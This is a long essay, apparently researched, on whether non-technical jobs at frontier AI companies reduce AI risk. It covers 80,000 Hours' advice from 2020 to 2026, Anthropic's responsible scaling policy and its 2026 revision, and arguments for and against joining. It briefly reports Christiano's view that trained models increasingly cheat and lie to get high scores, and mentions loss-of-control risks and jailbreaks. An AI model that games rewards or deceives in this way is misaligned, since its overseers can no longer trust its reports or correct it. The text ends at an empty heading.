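# Non-technical jobs at leading AI companies as a way to reduce AI risk

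## What 80,000 Hours recommended in 2020 and how the advice changed

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models, employ many people outside research and coding to draft policy, recruit staff, deal with the press, organise projects, sell products and raise money. Some of them took their jobs because they fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and think they can make one less likely from the inside. Critics reply that most such jobs help the companies build dangerous systems sooner. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours has advised readers on this choice since 2020 and is now considerably less encouraging than it was then.

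80,000 Hours is a British charity that researches which careers do the most good. It publishes articles, a podcast and a job board, and over a million people visit its site each year. The name comes from the length of an average career in hours, as Zershaaneh Qureshi, one of its podcast hosts, explains. It reached 50 staff in early 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026), which also announced a career guide with a chapter on why AI is "the most pressing issue facing society". The charity had reorganised itself around that view a year earlier. In 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it wrote that many of its staff already ranked the risks from AI first. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans.)

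The ranking reflects a concern that people could lose control of AI systems. Money, computing power and access tend to help systems that pursue goals, whatever the goals are, and people keep giving such systems more responsibility because they are useful. If the systems' goals turn out to differ from ours, people may no longer be able to take control back, and nobody yet has a reliable method for making the goals match. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) presents a recent version of this concern from Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method of training models on human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them.

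A non-technical role is any job other than research or engineering, such as policy, operations, communications, strategy, legal work or recruiting. Some non-technical roles are risk-targeted, such as writing a company's safety policy, and exist mainly to reduce catastrophic risk. Most are general company roles, such as sales, marketing or fundraising, and mainly make the company more successful. Career capital is the skills, contacts, credentials and character that help a person do more good later. Texts from before 2024 usually call leading AI companies "leading AI labs".

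### The 2020 entry

In 2020, 80,000 Hours recommended a short list of "priority paths", careers it had investigated and thought especially promising for many of its readers. The list included technical AI safety research and AI policy. Arden Koehler's August 2020 post for the charity, *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths*, listed fourteen further options, including "Non-technical roles in leading AI labs". The charity had not studied some of these options enough to make them priority paths, judged others slightly less useful than a priority path for someone who could do either, and thought a few too risky or too small to absorb many people. Koehler did not say which of these reasons applied to the AI lab roles.

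Koehler asked six advisers which paths they thought people undervalued, and leaned towards listing any path that came up twice. The team then spent a little time looking into each, so the entry is an informed guess, which is how Koehler presented it.

The 2020 entry also covers fewer people than its title suggests. Koehler wrote that talented people "focused on safety and social impact" may be very valuable at top labs even when they "aren't in technical or policy roles". The entry leaves out policy roles because the charity already recommended them separately. Later advice is harder to compare with it because that advice discusses policy staff and everyone else together, while the 2020 entry excludes the non-technical work with the most obvious case for reducing risk.

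Koehler suggested that such a person could talk publicly about their organisation's efforts to build safe and beneficial AI (the example came from DeepMind), which might shift the wider culture around AI. They could also help recruit safety-minded researchers, design internal processes that make researchers consider social impact more systematically, or help teams coordinate on safety-related projects. Koehler was unsure which jobs were best but guessed strategy, ethics and communications. The alternative was a support job, in operations or project management, that makes a lab's safety team more effective.

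Apart from the DeepMind example, the entry has no cases of anyone doing these things and no estimate of how much they help. The closest figure is in the neighbouring entry on personal assistants, where Koehler guessed that a very good assistant can make someone 10% more productive. If that guess also held for an operations manager's effect on each member of a ten-person safety team, the manager would add about as much as one extra researcher. This would reduce AI risk only if the team's research does.

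Koehler also wrote that working at a lab builds career capital, because staff learn what the labs are doing and how the strategic landscape looks, which is useful for a later job in AI policy. Koehler warned that some roles could have a "veneer of contributing to AI safety" while doing little to prevent bad outcomes, so readers should think critically about which work is useful. This warning was about wasted effort. Koehler did not discuss in the entry whether a job at a lab could make things worse, or which labs deserve trust.

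The one apparent exception is probably a later insertion. Koehler posted a first version of the list in June 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. Its entry on AI labs matches the August version almost word for word, except that the August post now has a sentence pointing readers to an article on whether it is good to work at a leading lab at all. The charity first published that article in June 2023, so somebody most likely added the sentence afterwards, despite a note in the post that the charity would not keep it up to date. The entry on AI hardware has gained a similar pointer, on whether supporting AI labs could cause harm. The AI labs entry also moved from twelfth place in June to second in August, but Koehler gave no reason for the order in either version, so the move may not be significant.

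### From a few harmful jobs to most of them

Benjamin Hilton wrote 80,000 Hours' full review of technical and non-technical jobs at AI companies. A copy from May 2024 is titled *Should you work at a leading AI company?*. The current version, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), keeps the original publication date but was substantially rewritten in August 2024. Both versions give the same official verdict, "it's complicated", although much else changed.

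| | 80,000 Hours, 2020 | 80,000 Hours, 2023 | 80,000 Hours, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles favoured | Strategy, ethics, communications; operations or project management for a safety team | Safety research; internal safety policy; working out what to lobby for; information security | Safety research; governance research and advocacy; designing and carrying out safety policies; information security |
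| Roles warned against | Any with only a veneer of safety | Marketing, commercialisation, fundraising; making the training of very large models more efficient | Business, product, marketing, design, communications, fundraising, HR, sales, operations; making models more powerful |
| Trust in the companies | Not discussed | The top three seem "reasonably inclined towards safety" | Varies by company; readers should check conduct, with specific doubts about OpenAI |

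Hilton thought a leading AI company could be crucial to preventing a catastrophe if it was careful, but could cause one if it was careless. To do good, a company has to stay near the front and still put safety first often enough, which Hilton compared to walking a tightrope. He thought it plausible that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all managing this, but was not really sure, and he declined to recommend one over another. On that view, many jobs at these companies looked good. The companies often lacked the staff to write decent internal policies, for example on testing their models for dangers, or to decide what to ask governments for. Hilton's warning about non-technical work was mild by comparison. He thought marketing, commercialisation and fundraising probably add to hype and acceleration (bringing powerful AI sooner, leaving less time to make it safe), and so were "somewhat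 likely to be harmful".

He told readers to avoid these jobs unless they felt "awesome" about the company being a force for good. The 2024 rewrite keeps this test, including the word "awesome", but applies it to far more people. 80,000 Hours now writes that the main effect of the "vast majority" of jobs at frontier AI companies is to boost the company and speed up progress towards AI that transforms the world. It recommends avoiding all of these jobs, including HR and operations, unless the reader has that same high level of trust in the company's leadership and structures.

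80,000 Hours favours jobs whose value depends less on the employer. Among non-technical roles, these are governance research and advocacy, and designing and implementing policies such as a responsible scaling policy (a company's written rules tying its safety measures to how dangerous its models become). The charity thinks people in these roles can reduce risk even if the company as a whole is making the world more dangerous, whereas general company roles do good or harm mainly by helping the company succeed. It guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible the company is, but that working in communications "very much isn't". A skilled press officer makes a company's safety claims more persuasive whether or not they are true.

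The value of a communications job depends on whether the company's claims are true. In 2020, by contrast, Koehler put communications among the most promising options. The charity's view of recruiting and operations has worsened too, since both HR and operations are on the 2024 list of jobs to avoid. But the advice has changed less than the job titles suggest. Koehler was writing about people who would use such jobs for safety, and in a footnote to the rewrite the charity still guesses that roles like an operations job aimed at coordinating a safety team with the rest of the organisation are often helpful. By the same logic, a recruiter who hires only for the safety team would also be in a favoured role, although the charity does not discuss that case.

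80,000 Hours therefore sorts these jobs by purpose, which can change after someone is hired. It has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for roles aimed at reducing risk try out for other jobs instead, and it tells readers to act if their own role moves away from its original purpose. It also has a reservation about the governance jobs it favours, because staff in them have a conflict of interest when they help companies shape the rules that will bind those companies and their competitors.

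80,000 Hours also now writes that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join, only a bonus for someone who expects to do good in other ways. The earlier advice gave such influence more weight. Koehler's first suggestion was to shift the culture around AI, and Hilton counted the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance, security and standards among the main advantages of working there.

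Trust in the companies also fell, largely because of events at OpenAI, including the departure of senior safety staff in spring 2024. *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* argued that the charity should go further and stop advertising the company's vacancies. The rewrite replaces Hilton's rough approval of three companies with advice on how to check them. It recommends looking at large expenditures and other costly commitments, and discounting what employees say, since companies select staff who believe in their decisions. It cites the rating site AI Lab Watch, which gave Anthropic the highest overall score. The charity discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

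Hilton's version drew on two opinion surveys of people the charity considered well informed, and the rewrite drew on three. The one survey the charity published was about whether to take jobs that advance AI capabilities. The charity approached 22 people for it and got 11 responses, and the respondents disagreed with each other. That question is only loosely related to the one a recruiter or press officer faces, so the charity's sorting of non-technical roles rests mostly on its own reasoning.

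### The advice in late 2026

Hilton's review pointed readers to a separate review of non-technical roles. The separate review's old web address now opens Hilton's, which covers all jobs, so the charity's main guidance on non-technical roles is a few passages in that general review. It still describes the industry "as of summer 2024", with small later edits. It also says transformative AI is coming "potentially in the next few decades", whereas 80,000 Hours elsewhere puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%. This difference especially matters for junior staff. The review tells them that career capital can count for more than direct impact, partly because they will have time to use it, and that argument is weaker if the critical years are close.

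The newest advice on 80,000 Hours' page is in the podcast list at the bottom. On 2 September 2026 the list began with an interview with Karnofsky. By 17 November three items were listed above it, including two monologues by the host, Rob Wiblin, which 80,000 Hours summarises on its site.

In *It's time for frontier AI staff to reassess their work*, Wiblin asks everyone at an AI company to check whether their current role is their best opportunity for impact, and to move if it isn't. He asks this because many technical staff, including the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, believe that companies could hand AI research over entirely to AI systems as early as 2027. Wiblin argues that anyone who believes this should make sure their job either delays the handover or makes it less likely to end badly. He lists eight changes in the strategic situation. Several concern technical work, such as monitoring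 models' written reasoning, but others apply to non-technical staff. He argues that there is "ever less need" to help with purely commercial work, that working to control the pace at which the most capable models advance is a large new opportunity, that staff have a shrinking window to organise as a group, and that some new openings outside the companies are worth considering.

Wiblin's point about commercial work, as the charity summarises it, goes further than the 2024 rewrite because it makes no exception for general roles at a company the reader trusts.

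The other monologue presents putting pressure on AI companies, or being "a pain in the ass" to them, as a legitimate career. Wiblin wants more employees to argue openly, on the merits, for their companies to do better. Outside the companies, he wants more investigators to uncover misconduct, more experts to brief journalists and politicians, and more campaigners to direct public attention. He thinks such efforts have an impressive record given how little work has gone into them. His explanation is that many staff can be persuaded and that companies competing for talent need to look like the good guys.

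This is in tension with the review that links to it, where the charity warns that internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignations will in many cases probably make no difference, or could backfire. The two are partly compatible, since Wiblin is mostly addressing people who already work at the companies or who would press them from outside, and the review is for people deciding whether to join. A person can think that a policy or operations employee should speak up and still doubt that the chance to do so is a good enough reason to apply.

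## The case for taking these jobs

Apart from the chance to speak up, there are four main arguments for taking a job at a frontier AI company. First, some work reduces risk whoever the employer is. Second, support staff can make safety researchers more productive. Third, a careful company could improve the whole industry, so helping it succeed would help everyone. Fourth, the job prepares people for later work in government or oversight. Someone who considers every AI company reckless can accept all of these except the third.

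### Work aimed at risk, whoever the employer is

Jobs aimed at reducing risk can help even at a company that makes things worse overall, and 80,000 Hours thinks insiders can often do this work better than outsiders. Someone who writes safety procedures needs to know how colleagues actually train and release models, and needs their cooperation. Insiders also have more information. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes redacted reports on its models' risks but shares the full versions with staff who have regular clearance.

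Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes such a job in detail. Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy. Anthropic wanted its models to withstand jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) by people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Researchers built classifiers, which block dangerous requests and answers. But other staff had to fit the classifiers into the products, handle complaints when they blocked harmless requests, decide which customers to exempt, and get partner companies that offer the models to run the same classifiers. These tasks fell to departments with different managers and priorities. A designated officer met with the departments regularly to coordinate the work, and Karnofsky advised many of the teams.

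Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something like the policy, though he is unsure it was worth the effort. He is judging his own work, at a company whose president he is married to, so his praise deserves somewhat less weight. Still, his account shows why a good filter wasn't enough, and much of the remaining work was non-technical.

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, imagines a rushed developer that largely disregards the risk of its models pursuing the wrong goals. About ten employees take that risk seriously, but they have little budget or influence. Shlegeris thinks they could still gather evidence of danger, introduce some safeguards and do safety research if their measures are cheap, need little computing power and make few demands on colleagues. Otherwise the company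 would probably reverse them.

This is a thought experiment, and it mostly concerns technical staff. But it suggests that an operations or policy person at a careless company could help by making a safeguard less of a nuisance, so that the company keeps it. It also suggests that a handful of employees with little influence probably couldn't delay a major release, because delays are expensive.

### Support work

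An operations manager can reduce risk indirectly by saving safety researchers time. Karnofsky worries that safety-minded staff, who often do much of the work that a safety policy creates, can neglect more important things to comply with it. A capable operations manager could do some of that work for them.

A 2020 list from 80,000 Hours includes a guess that an assistant makes the person they support 10% more productive. If an operations lead helped each of ten safety researchers that much, the lead would add one researcher's output (10 × 0.10 = 1). This calculation is purely illustrative, but a gain of that size is plausible when one improvement helps the whole team, such as faster approval for computing time. If the lead had to divide the same effort among the ten, as with managing their diaries, each would gain 1% and the total would be a tenth of a researcher's output. The larger estimate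 also assumes that the job would otherwise go unfilled. If the company would have hired someone else who raised productivity by 7%, the better candidate would add only 0.3 of a researcher's output.

The same calculation applies to a team that makes models more powerful, but there the extra output speeds up AI development. An applicant for an operations job therefore needs to know which team the job supports and how likely the job is to stay with that team.

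### Helping a careful company succeed

According to 80,000 Hours, a responsible AI company could make everyone safer by developing practices that rivals copy, sharing research done on the most capable models, warning the world credibly if it finds danger, and lobbying for good rules. The charity has the impression that AI companies were instrumental in the 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A company near the front of the industry can do these things best, so a salesperson or fundraiser who strengthened a responsible one would also reduce risk. This is the only one of the four arguments that supports general company roles.

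Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this, and he calls the process a "Race to the Top". If he is right, recruiters and press officers matter, since candidates have to hear about a practice before it can attract them. But Amodei doesn't name a rival that has changed course in this way. He also concedes that the process works best for the leading company, and that being ahead accelerates the field.

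### What happened to the responsible scaling policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the best test of this argument, because the company designed it partly to influence rivals. The first version, from September 2023, defined safety levels with stricter precautions for more dangerous models. It committed Anthropic to pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to take the required precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes this commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect, and says the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

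80,000 Hours thinks the policy influenced OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which both appeared within about a year. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks and say these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

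Anthropic's staff deserve only part of the credit for this. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that an outside group, ARC Evals (now METR), had originated the framework. Karnofsky helped METR develop and pitch the idea before he worked at Anthropic, and the British government was promoting similar policies. Some rivals might have adopted such a policy anyway. Anthropic's staff probably added a working example, which matters because, in Karnofsky's experience, policymakers care enormously about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry much. He thinks it is far easier to require something that companies already do.

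In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for action by others. The US federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. And some precautions for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

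The old promise was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 version already had an exception for extreme emergencies, and that in October 2024 the second version broadened it to let Anthropic lower its precautions if a competitor was about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had already thought an actual pause unlikely. The new version also still includes some promises to delay. If Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its closest competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe, it will hold back a highly capable model until it can make such a case for its own.

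Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and led the rewrite. He writes that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. Staff knew that declaring a model past one of the higher thresholds could force a ruinous pause with little public benefit, so they were under enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't crossed the threshold. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls as a result, but he also doesn't believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. That is a serious problem for the argument that a careful company helps everyone, at least where being careful means falling behind.

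For someone considering a policy job, the episode suggests that promises about future sacrifices are fragile. This one lasted 29 months, and one of the people who had promoted such policies led its removal. Measures that staff had already implemented lasted better. Anthropic kept its weapons filters and existing security controls, and the new laws still require companies to publish safety frameworks, although Karnofsky notes that no law comes close to requiring a pause. But companies can also narrow current safeguards. Anthropic (2026) records in its version history that in May 2025, the month it activated its stricter security standard, it changed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

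The replacement has produced some results. Anthropic now publishes nonbinding safety goals, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met one in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding jailbreaks. Karnofsky wanted goals that were ambitious but achievable, and this one fits that description. But Anthropic chooses the goals and judges its own progress, so meeting them is weaker evidence than meeting a standard set by someone else.

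A harder test came in November, when the AI newsletter writer Nicholas Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic had told investors it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to have, rather than on current ones. Karnofsky had expected that declaring a model past the equivalent threshold in the old policy would force a pause or slowdown, but the new policy gave management more discretion. On 30 November Amodei announced a six-week delay to the next model and moved over 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

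So Anthropic slowed down even without its old promise, at some commercial cost. This is moderately good evidence that its leadership can be trusted, but much weaker evidence that its policy staff have power, who now have fewer written commitments to point to if they think six weeks is too short.

### Career capital for government and oversight

80,000 Hours still considers frontier AI companies among the best places to gain career capital for AI safety work, partly because staff see new models up close and meet many of the people who will shape the technology. A regulator or auditor who knows how a company decides on releases should find it easier to ask the right questions.

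Experience at an AI company can also count against people who apply for oversight jobs, because governments and independent evaluators may worry about an applicant's history with the company, especially if the applicant still owns shares in it. Anthropic has strict rules about such ties for the outside experts who review its risk reports. Nobody who conducts a review, or manages those who do, may have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there, such as a marriage or a shared home. A former employee would have to sell any Anthropic shares before taking such a job. People who want to move into oversight should find out early whether they could sell their shares.

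### Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, mostly studying the risks from advanced AI. When he left for Anthropic, he publicly explained why. His new job was to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, including the document that sets out how Claude should behave. This work is somewhere between research and policy, so his reasoning applies better to roles aimed at reducing AI risk than to sales or fundraising.

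Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, argues that such documents could matter a great deal as models gain superhuman abilities, and that his background suits the work. He also wanted direct contact with an industry he had written about from a distance. He takes seriously the objection that the main danger comes from models that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He replies that even obedient models pose some catastrophic risk, since following flawed instructions could lead to disaster, and that the instructions also affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

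Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world, but he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse when he imagines the industry without it. He is also wary of arguments that depend on the company doing the right thing at a heavy commercial cost. But the question doesn't settle his decision about working there. He reasons that an employee normally strengthens whatever the institution is doing, but that a particular job can push in a better direction. He knows safety-focused people at institutions he considers worse than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to work there.

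Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's safety talent, but he joined anyway because this particular work seemed notably better for him there. To protect his ability to speak publicly, he agreed with Anthropic before joining that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. If he couldn't write as he wanted to, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. A junior communications hire probably can't negotiate such terms the way an established writer can.

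Carlsmith has much graver doubts about the whole enterprise. He sees a double-digit chance that this technology destroys humanity's future, and thinks no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). To him, the only viable justification for trying is that someone else might build it anyway. He would prefer enforceable limits on everyone, but he doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone or that worried people should refuse to work there. He wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would leave the race if that became the right choice. Three months before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, he also noted that people can rely on such policies only so far, because companies can revise them.

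One reader commented that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic", and that Carlsmith could instead have campaigned for a treaty to restrain all the companies. Carlsmith had partly answered this. He thinks the world needs both progress on making AI safe and limits on building it, and that insiders can also promote limits, for example by sharing evidence of danger. His essay makes a reasonable case that the job could do good. But he writes that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more good elsewhere, and he chose not to explain his thinking on that, so readers cannot check whether the job was better than his alternatives.

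## The case against taking these jobs

Carlsmith joined Anthropic to improve how a model behaves. Most non-technical jobs have a weaker connection to safety. The main objection to them is that they speed up AI development, an argument 80,000 Hours calls "very powerful".

### How a sales job speeds up AI

A marketer brings in customers, a fundraiser brings in investors, and a recruiter fills research jobs faster. The company spends the extra money on chips, and the extra researchers train larger models. 80,000 Hours has the impression that training larger models, with more data and computing power, does the most to speed up the arrival of AI that transforms the world. If such AI arrives earlier, researchers have less time to learn how to control it and governments have less time to regulate it.

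The harm from AGI arriving earlier depends on how much safety work people can do beforehand. One of the eleven experts who responded to 80,000 Hours' survey, *Anonymous advice*, imagines a safety problem that takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study, or 10 years with one. If humanity survives for only five years after AGI appears, researchers can solve half the problem in that time and need ten years beforehand to solve the other half. Bringing AGI forward from ten years away to nine would then leave 5% of the problem unsolved. These numbers are illustrative, and someone who thinks almost all useful safety work requires very advanced models will care much less about a lost year.

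AI companies compete for limited chips, staff and investment, as 80,000 Hours notes, so one company's growth may come partly at its rivals' expense. A salesperson who takes a customer from a rival may do little to speed up the field, whereas one who persuades hospitals to buy AI for the first time adds to the industry's total income. But one company's success can also push its rivals to race, so even taking a rival's customer may do harm.

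Some people argue that moving faster now could make AI safer. If companies develop AI slowly while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, progress could later be very sudden, leaving little time to study models that are almost dangerous. OpenAI has made a version of this argument, although 80,000 Hours thinks its chief executive, Sam Altman, undermined it by pursuing large ventures in computing power. Remmelt, who wrote *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024), questions the argument itself in the comments on that post. According to Remmelt, chip production grows largely because AI companies buy so many chips, so a company that slowed down would also slow the growth of the stock. The money that fundraisers raise pays for many of those purchases.

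The argument is also weaker than it was a few years ago. It depends on moving fast while models are still too weak to be dangerous, but by September 2026 the heads of frontier AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

### Would someone else do the job anyway?

Many people apply to AI companies, so an applicant may think that turning down a harmful job changes nothing. A commenter on Remmelt's post extends this replaceability argument, saying that if safety-minded people stay away, the companies will hire others who do the same work nearly as well but care less about safety.

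80,000 Hours isn't convinced by the argument that someone else would do the job anyway. A job offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so an extra applicant probably increases the total amount of work done. 80,000 Hours also thinks common-sense morality weighs strongly against doing harmful work, even if someone else would do it.

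The commenter's point about values is stronger for some jobs than for others. Someone who worries about catastrophe may write a different safety policy than the next candidate would have. A salesperson's worries probably have little effect on sales. The main difference between two sales candidates is skill, and the more skilled one speeds up AI more.

One expert consulted by 80,000 Hours argued that a single person's contribution to acceleration is too small to matter much. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would enlarge the field by about 1/6,000. The expert thought that a safety-minded person who learned the field and gained influence in it would probably do enough good to far outweigh that contribution. 80,000 Hours finds some merit in this argument but is wary because people can use the same reasoning to justify unethical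 actions. It recommends trying hard to find another way to get the same experience.

The figure is also a poor guide to business jobs. The expert said the argument doesn't apply to big actors such as major labs and funders, and a fundraiser at a major lab helps one of those actors grow. The Associated Press (2026), in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, put Anthropic's November share offering at about $81 billion. One six-thousandth of that is about $13.5 million, which buys a lot of computing power. Nobody knows whether one more fundraiser would add that much, or anything at all, but even a small share of such a large sum can matter. Business jobs probably also have smaller benefits than technical ones, because selling AI teaches a person less about making it safe than building it does.

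### How the eleven experts divided

Of the eleven experts, roughly four opposed by default taking jobs that advance AI, four were fairly open to them, and three gave mixed answers. (80,000 Hours published the answers without sorting them, so this count involves some judgement.) One opponent compared AI companies to people pulling an asteroid towards Earth for profit. Another thought it extremely irresponsible to speed up a "friendly" company so that it could get ahead of the others. One of the more open experts thought an engineer's effect on the pace of AI is usually small and easy to outweigh, for example by helping the company do better safety research. Another hoped that staff could build trust between the largest companies, which might then agree on safety norms and enforce them.

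The mixed answers depended on details. For example, one expert favoured taking a very senior job whose purpose was to argue for safety from the inside, but not a junior one. This is discouraging for most applicants to non-technical jobs who hope to change a company's direction.

Although the question was mostly about research and engineering, two experts also criticised promotional work. One was happy for people early in their careers to take technical jobs, but thought that raising funds for a lab or hyping its results was likely to be bad unless the person really backed the lab. The other objected to showing off exciting capabilities and making AI companies look very profitable, because this draws more people and companies into the field. None of the eleven experts specifically defended such jobs. But two opinions are weak evidence, and the answers are more than three years old. The experts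 are also anonymous, so readers can't check which of them worked for AI companies.

### Speaking for the company

One of Remmelt's objections to safety research at AI companies is that it enables safety-washing, in which a company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers. The objection also applies to non-technical staff, who do much of that recruiting, lobbying and marketing. For example, a press officer could describe a good safety paper accurately and still leave the public trusting the company more than it deserves.

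Carlsmith also worried that people might take his own move as an endorsement of everything Anthropic does. He responded by publishing his disagreements. He is substantially more worried than his typical colleague about models pursuing the wrong goals, and he said he wouldn't feel obliged to defend the company's conduct. A press officer can't adopt that rule, because defending the company is a large part of the job.

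Policy staff also have a conflict of interest when they help shape the rules that govern their employer. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, discusses a leaked draft AI bill from Anthropic. He found it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, an existing proposal. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic's policy staff may have fought for the stronger parts, but outsiders can't tell, and an employee who lost the internal argument might still have to promote the resulting bill.

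80,000 Hours nonetheless thinks that governance staff at AI companies often do useful work, such as contributing to the 2023 executive order.

### Colleagues, pay and shares

Working at a leading AI company can also change what a person believes about the risks. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they wouldn't be surprised to hear of someone who joined OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, made friends with the researchers, came to admire the systems and ended up thinking the risks were overblown. That person might change their mind without hearing any argument that would have convinced them before they joined. Another expert had noticed that staff at such companies tend to think making AI safe will be fairly easy, and suspected motivated reasoning and social pressure.

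Both described personal impressions, mainly of technical staff, and optimists may be more likely to apply. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal of views is unlikely, because the leading companies take the risks at least somewhat seriously. Still, a much smaller change could keep someone in a harmful job. Press officers may be especially susceptible, since they spend their days making the company's case. But colleagues are sometimes right, and Carlsmith declined to rule out learning something that would move him closer to Anthropic's views.

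Money can also make it hard to leave. AI companies often pay partly in shares that employees earn by staying, and some people stay longer than they think they should. 80,000 Hours mentions these "golden handcuffs". Pay is especially high for technical staff, so the problem may be milder in operations or communications. A company can also restrict people after they leave, as OpenAI did until 2024 with non-disparagement agreements (promises not to criticise the company).

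Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Shultz (2026) writes in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the company now employs a number of new billionaires and multimillionaires. Staff can now see the market value of their shares every day, and a safety measure that hurts sales could visibly cost them money. But publicly traded shares are easier to sell, so once staff are free to sell them, they can reduce their dependence on the company, though shares they haven't yet earned still give them a reason to stay.

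Some people leave despite a financial reason to stay. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk of human extinction, two months before his shares were due to vest, according to press reports summarised in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026).

As safeguards, 80,000 Hours recommends that employees keep friends outside the company, stay in touch with people who worry about AI risk, save enough money to leave, regularly ask themselves whether they still could leave, and raise the most important problems at work. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable leaving Anthropic or seeing its shares lose value.

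Savings largely solve the financial problem. Friends are a less reliable protection against changed views, because the employee can ignore them. Writing down before starting which events would be reasons to quit, and giving the list to someone outside the company, would probably help. But none of this makes the work itself less harmful, because a fundraiser with good savings and sceptical friends still speeds up AI as much as any other equally skilled fundraiser until they resign.

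### The view that nobody should join

Joe Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, has written that he always says no when software engineers ask him whether to work at a frontier AI company. He thinks the companies' main product is research that brings superhuman machines closer, and that none of them is on track to make such machines safe. He makes no general exception for safety work, because he believes most of it enables or excuses building more powerful models.

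Rogero also doubts that new employees can change a company. They would have to reach an influential position without absorbing the company's outlook, push against its financial interests and survive the backlash. He sympathizes with the idea of insiders raising the alarm, but expects companies to restrict crucial information to senior staff. A whistleblower also usually gets only one chance, and evidence that alarms an insider may not convince the public. Rogero was addressing engineers, but a junior operations employee would probably see even less of the crucial information.

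Remmelt concludes that even safety research at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic does more harm than good. The two technical reasons are that safety methods can't keep up with increasingly complex models and that safety research helps companies build and sell better products. Two other reasons also apply to non-technical staff. One is safety-washing. The other is that competition changes a company's priorities, after which managers can give employees work they never signed up for, and those who refuse can lose their jobs.

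Remmelt also criticised 80,000 Hours for advertising jobs that looked like policy lobbying. Remmelt argued that technology companies normally lobby to open up markets and avoid restrictions, and that people should expect AI companies to do the same. Benjamin Hilton replied for the charity that working at a lab, even in a non-safety role, could be the best career step for some readers. The charity moved much closer to Remmelt's view of general company roles when it rewrote its review six months later.

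Remmelt's case is partly about what a whole community should do. Remmelt thinks that if organisations like 80,000 Hours publicly stopped recommending these jobs, worried people would realise that they may need to restrict the companies instead of joining them. Estimates of one person's impact leave out this effect. But a boycott puts little pressure on a company that can easily hire someone else, as it often can for sales. It would put more pressure on a company that needs scarce safety specialists, but their absence could also do the most damage.

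The view that people should never join these companies is most persuasive for general company roles. It is harder to accept for work like the job Karnofsky described of fitting Anthropic's weapons filters into its products. Rogero could reply that such filters make it easier to justify building the next model. That is possible, but turning down the work for that reason means accepting weaker protection now in the hope that companies will build less later.

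### Advisers with ties to the industry

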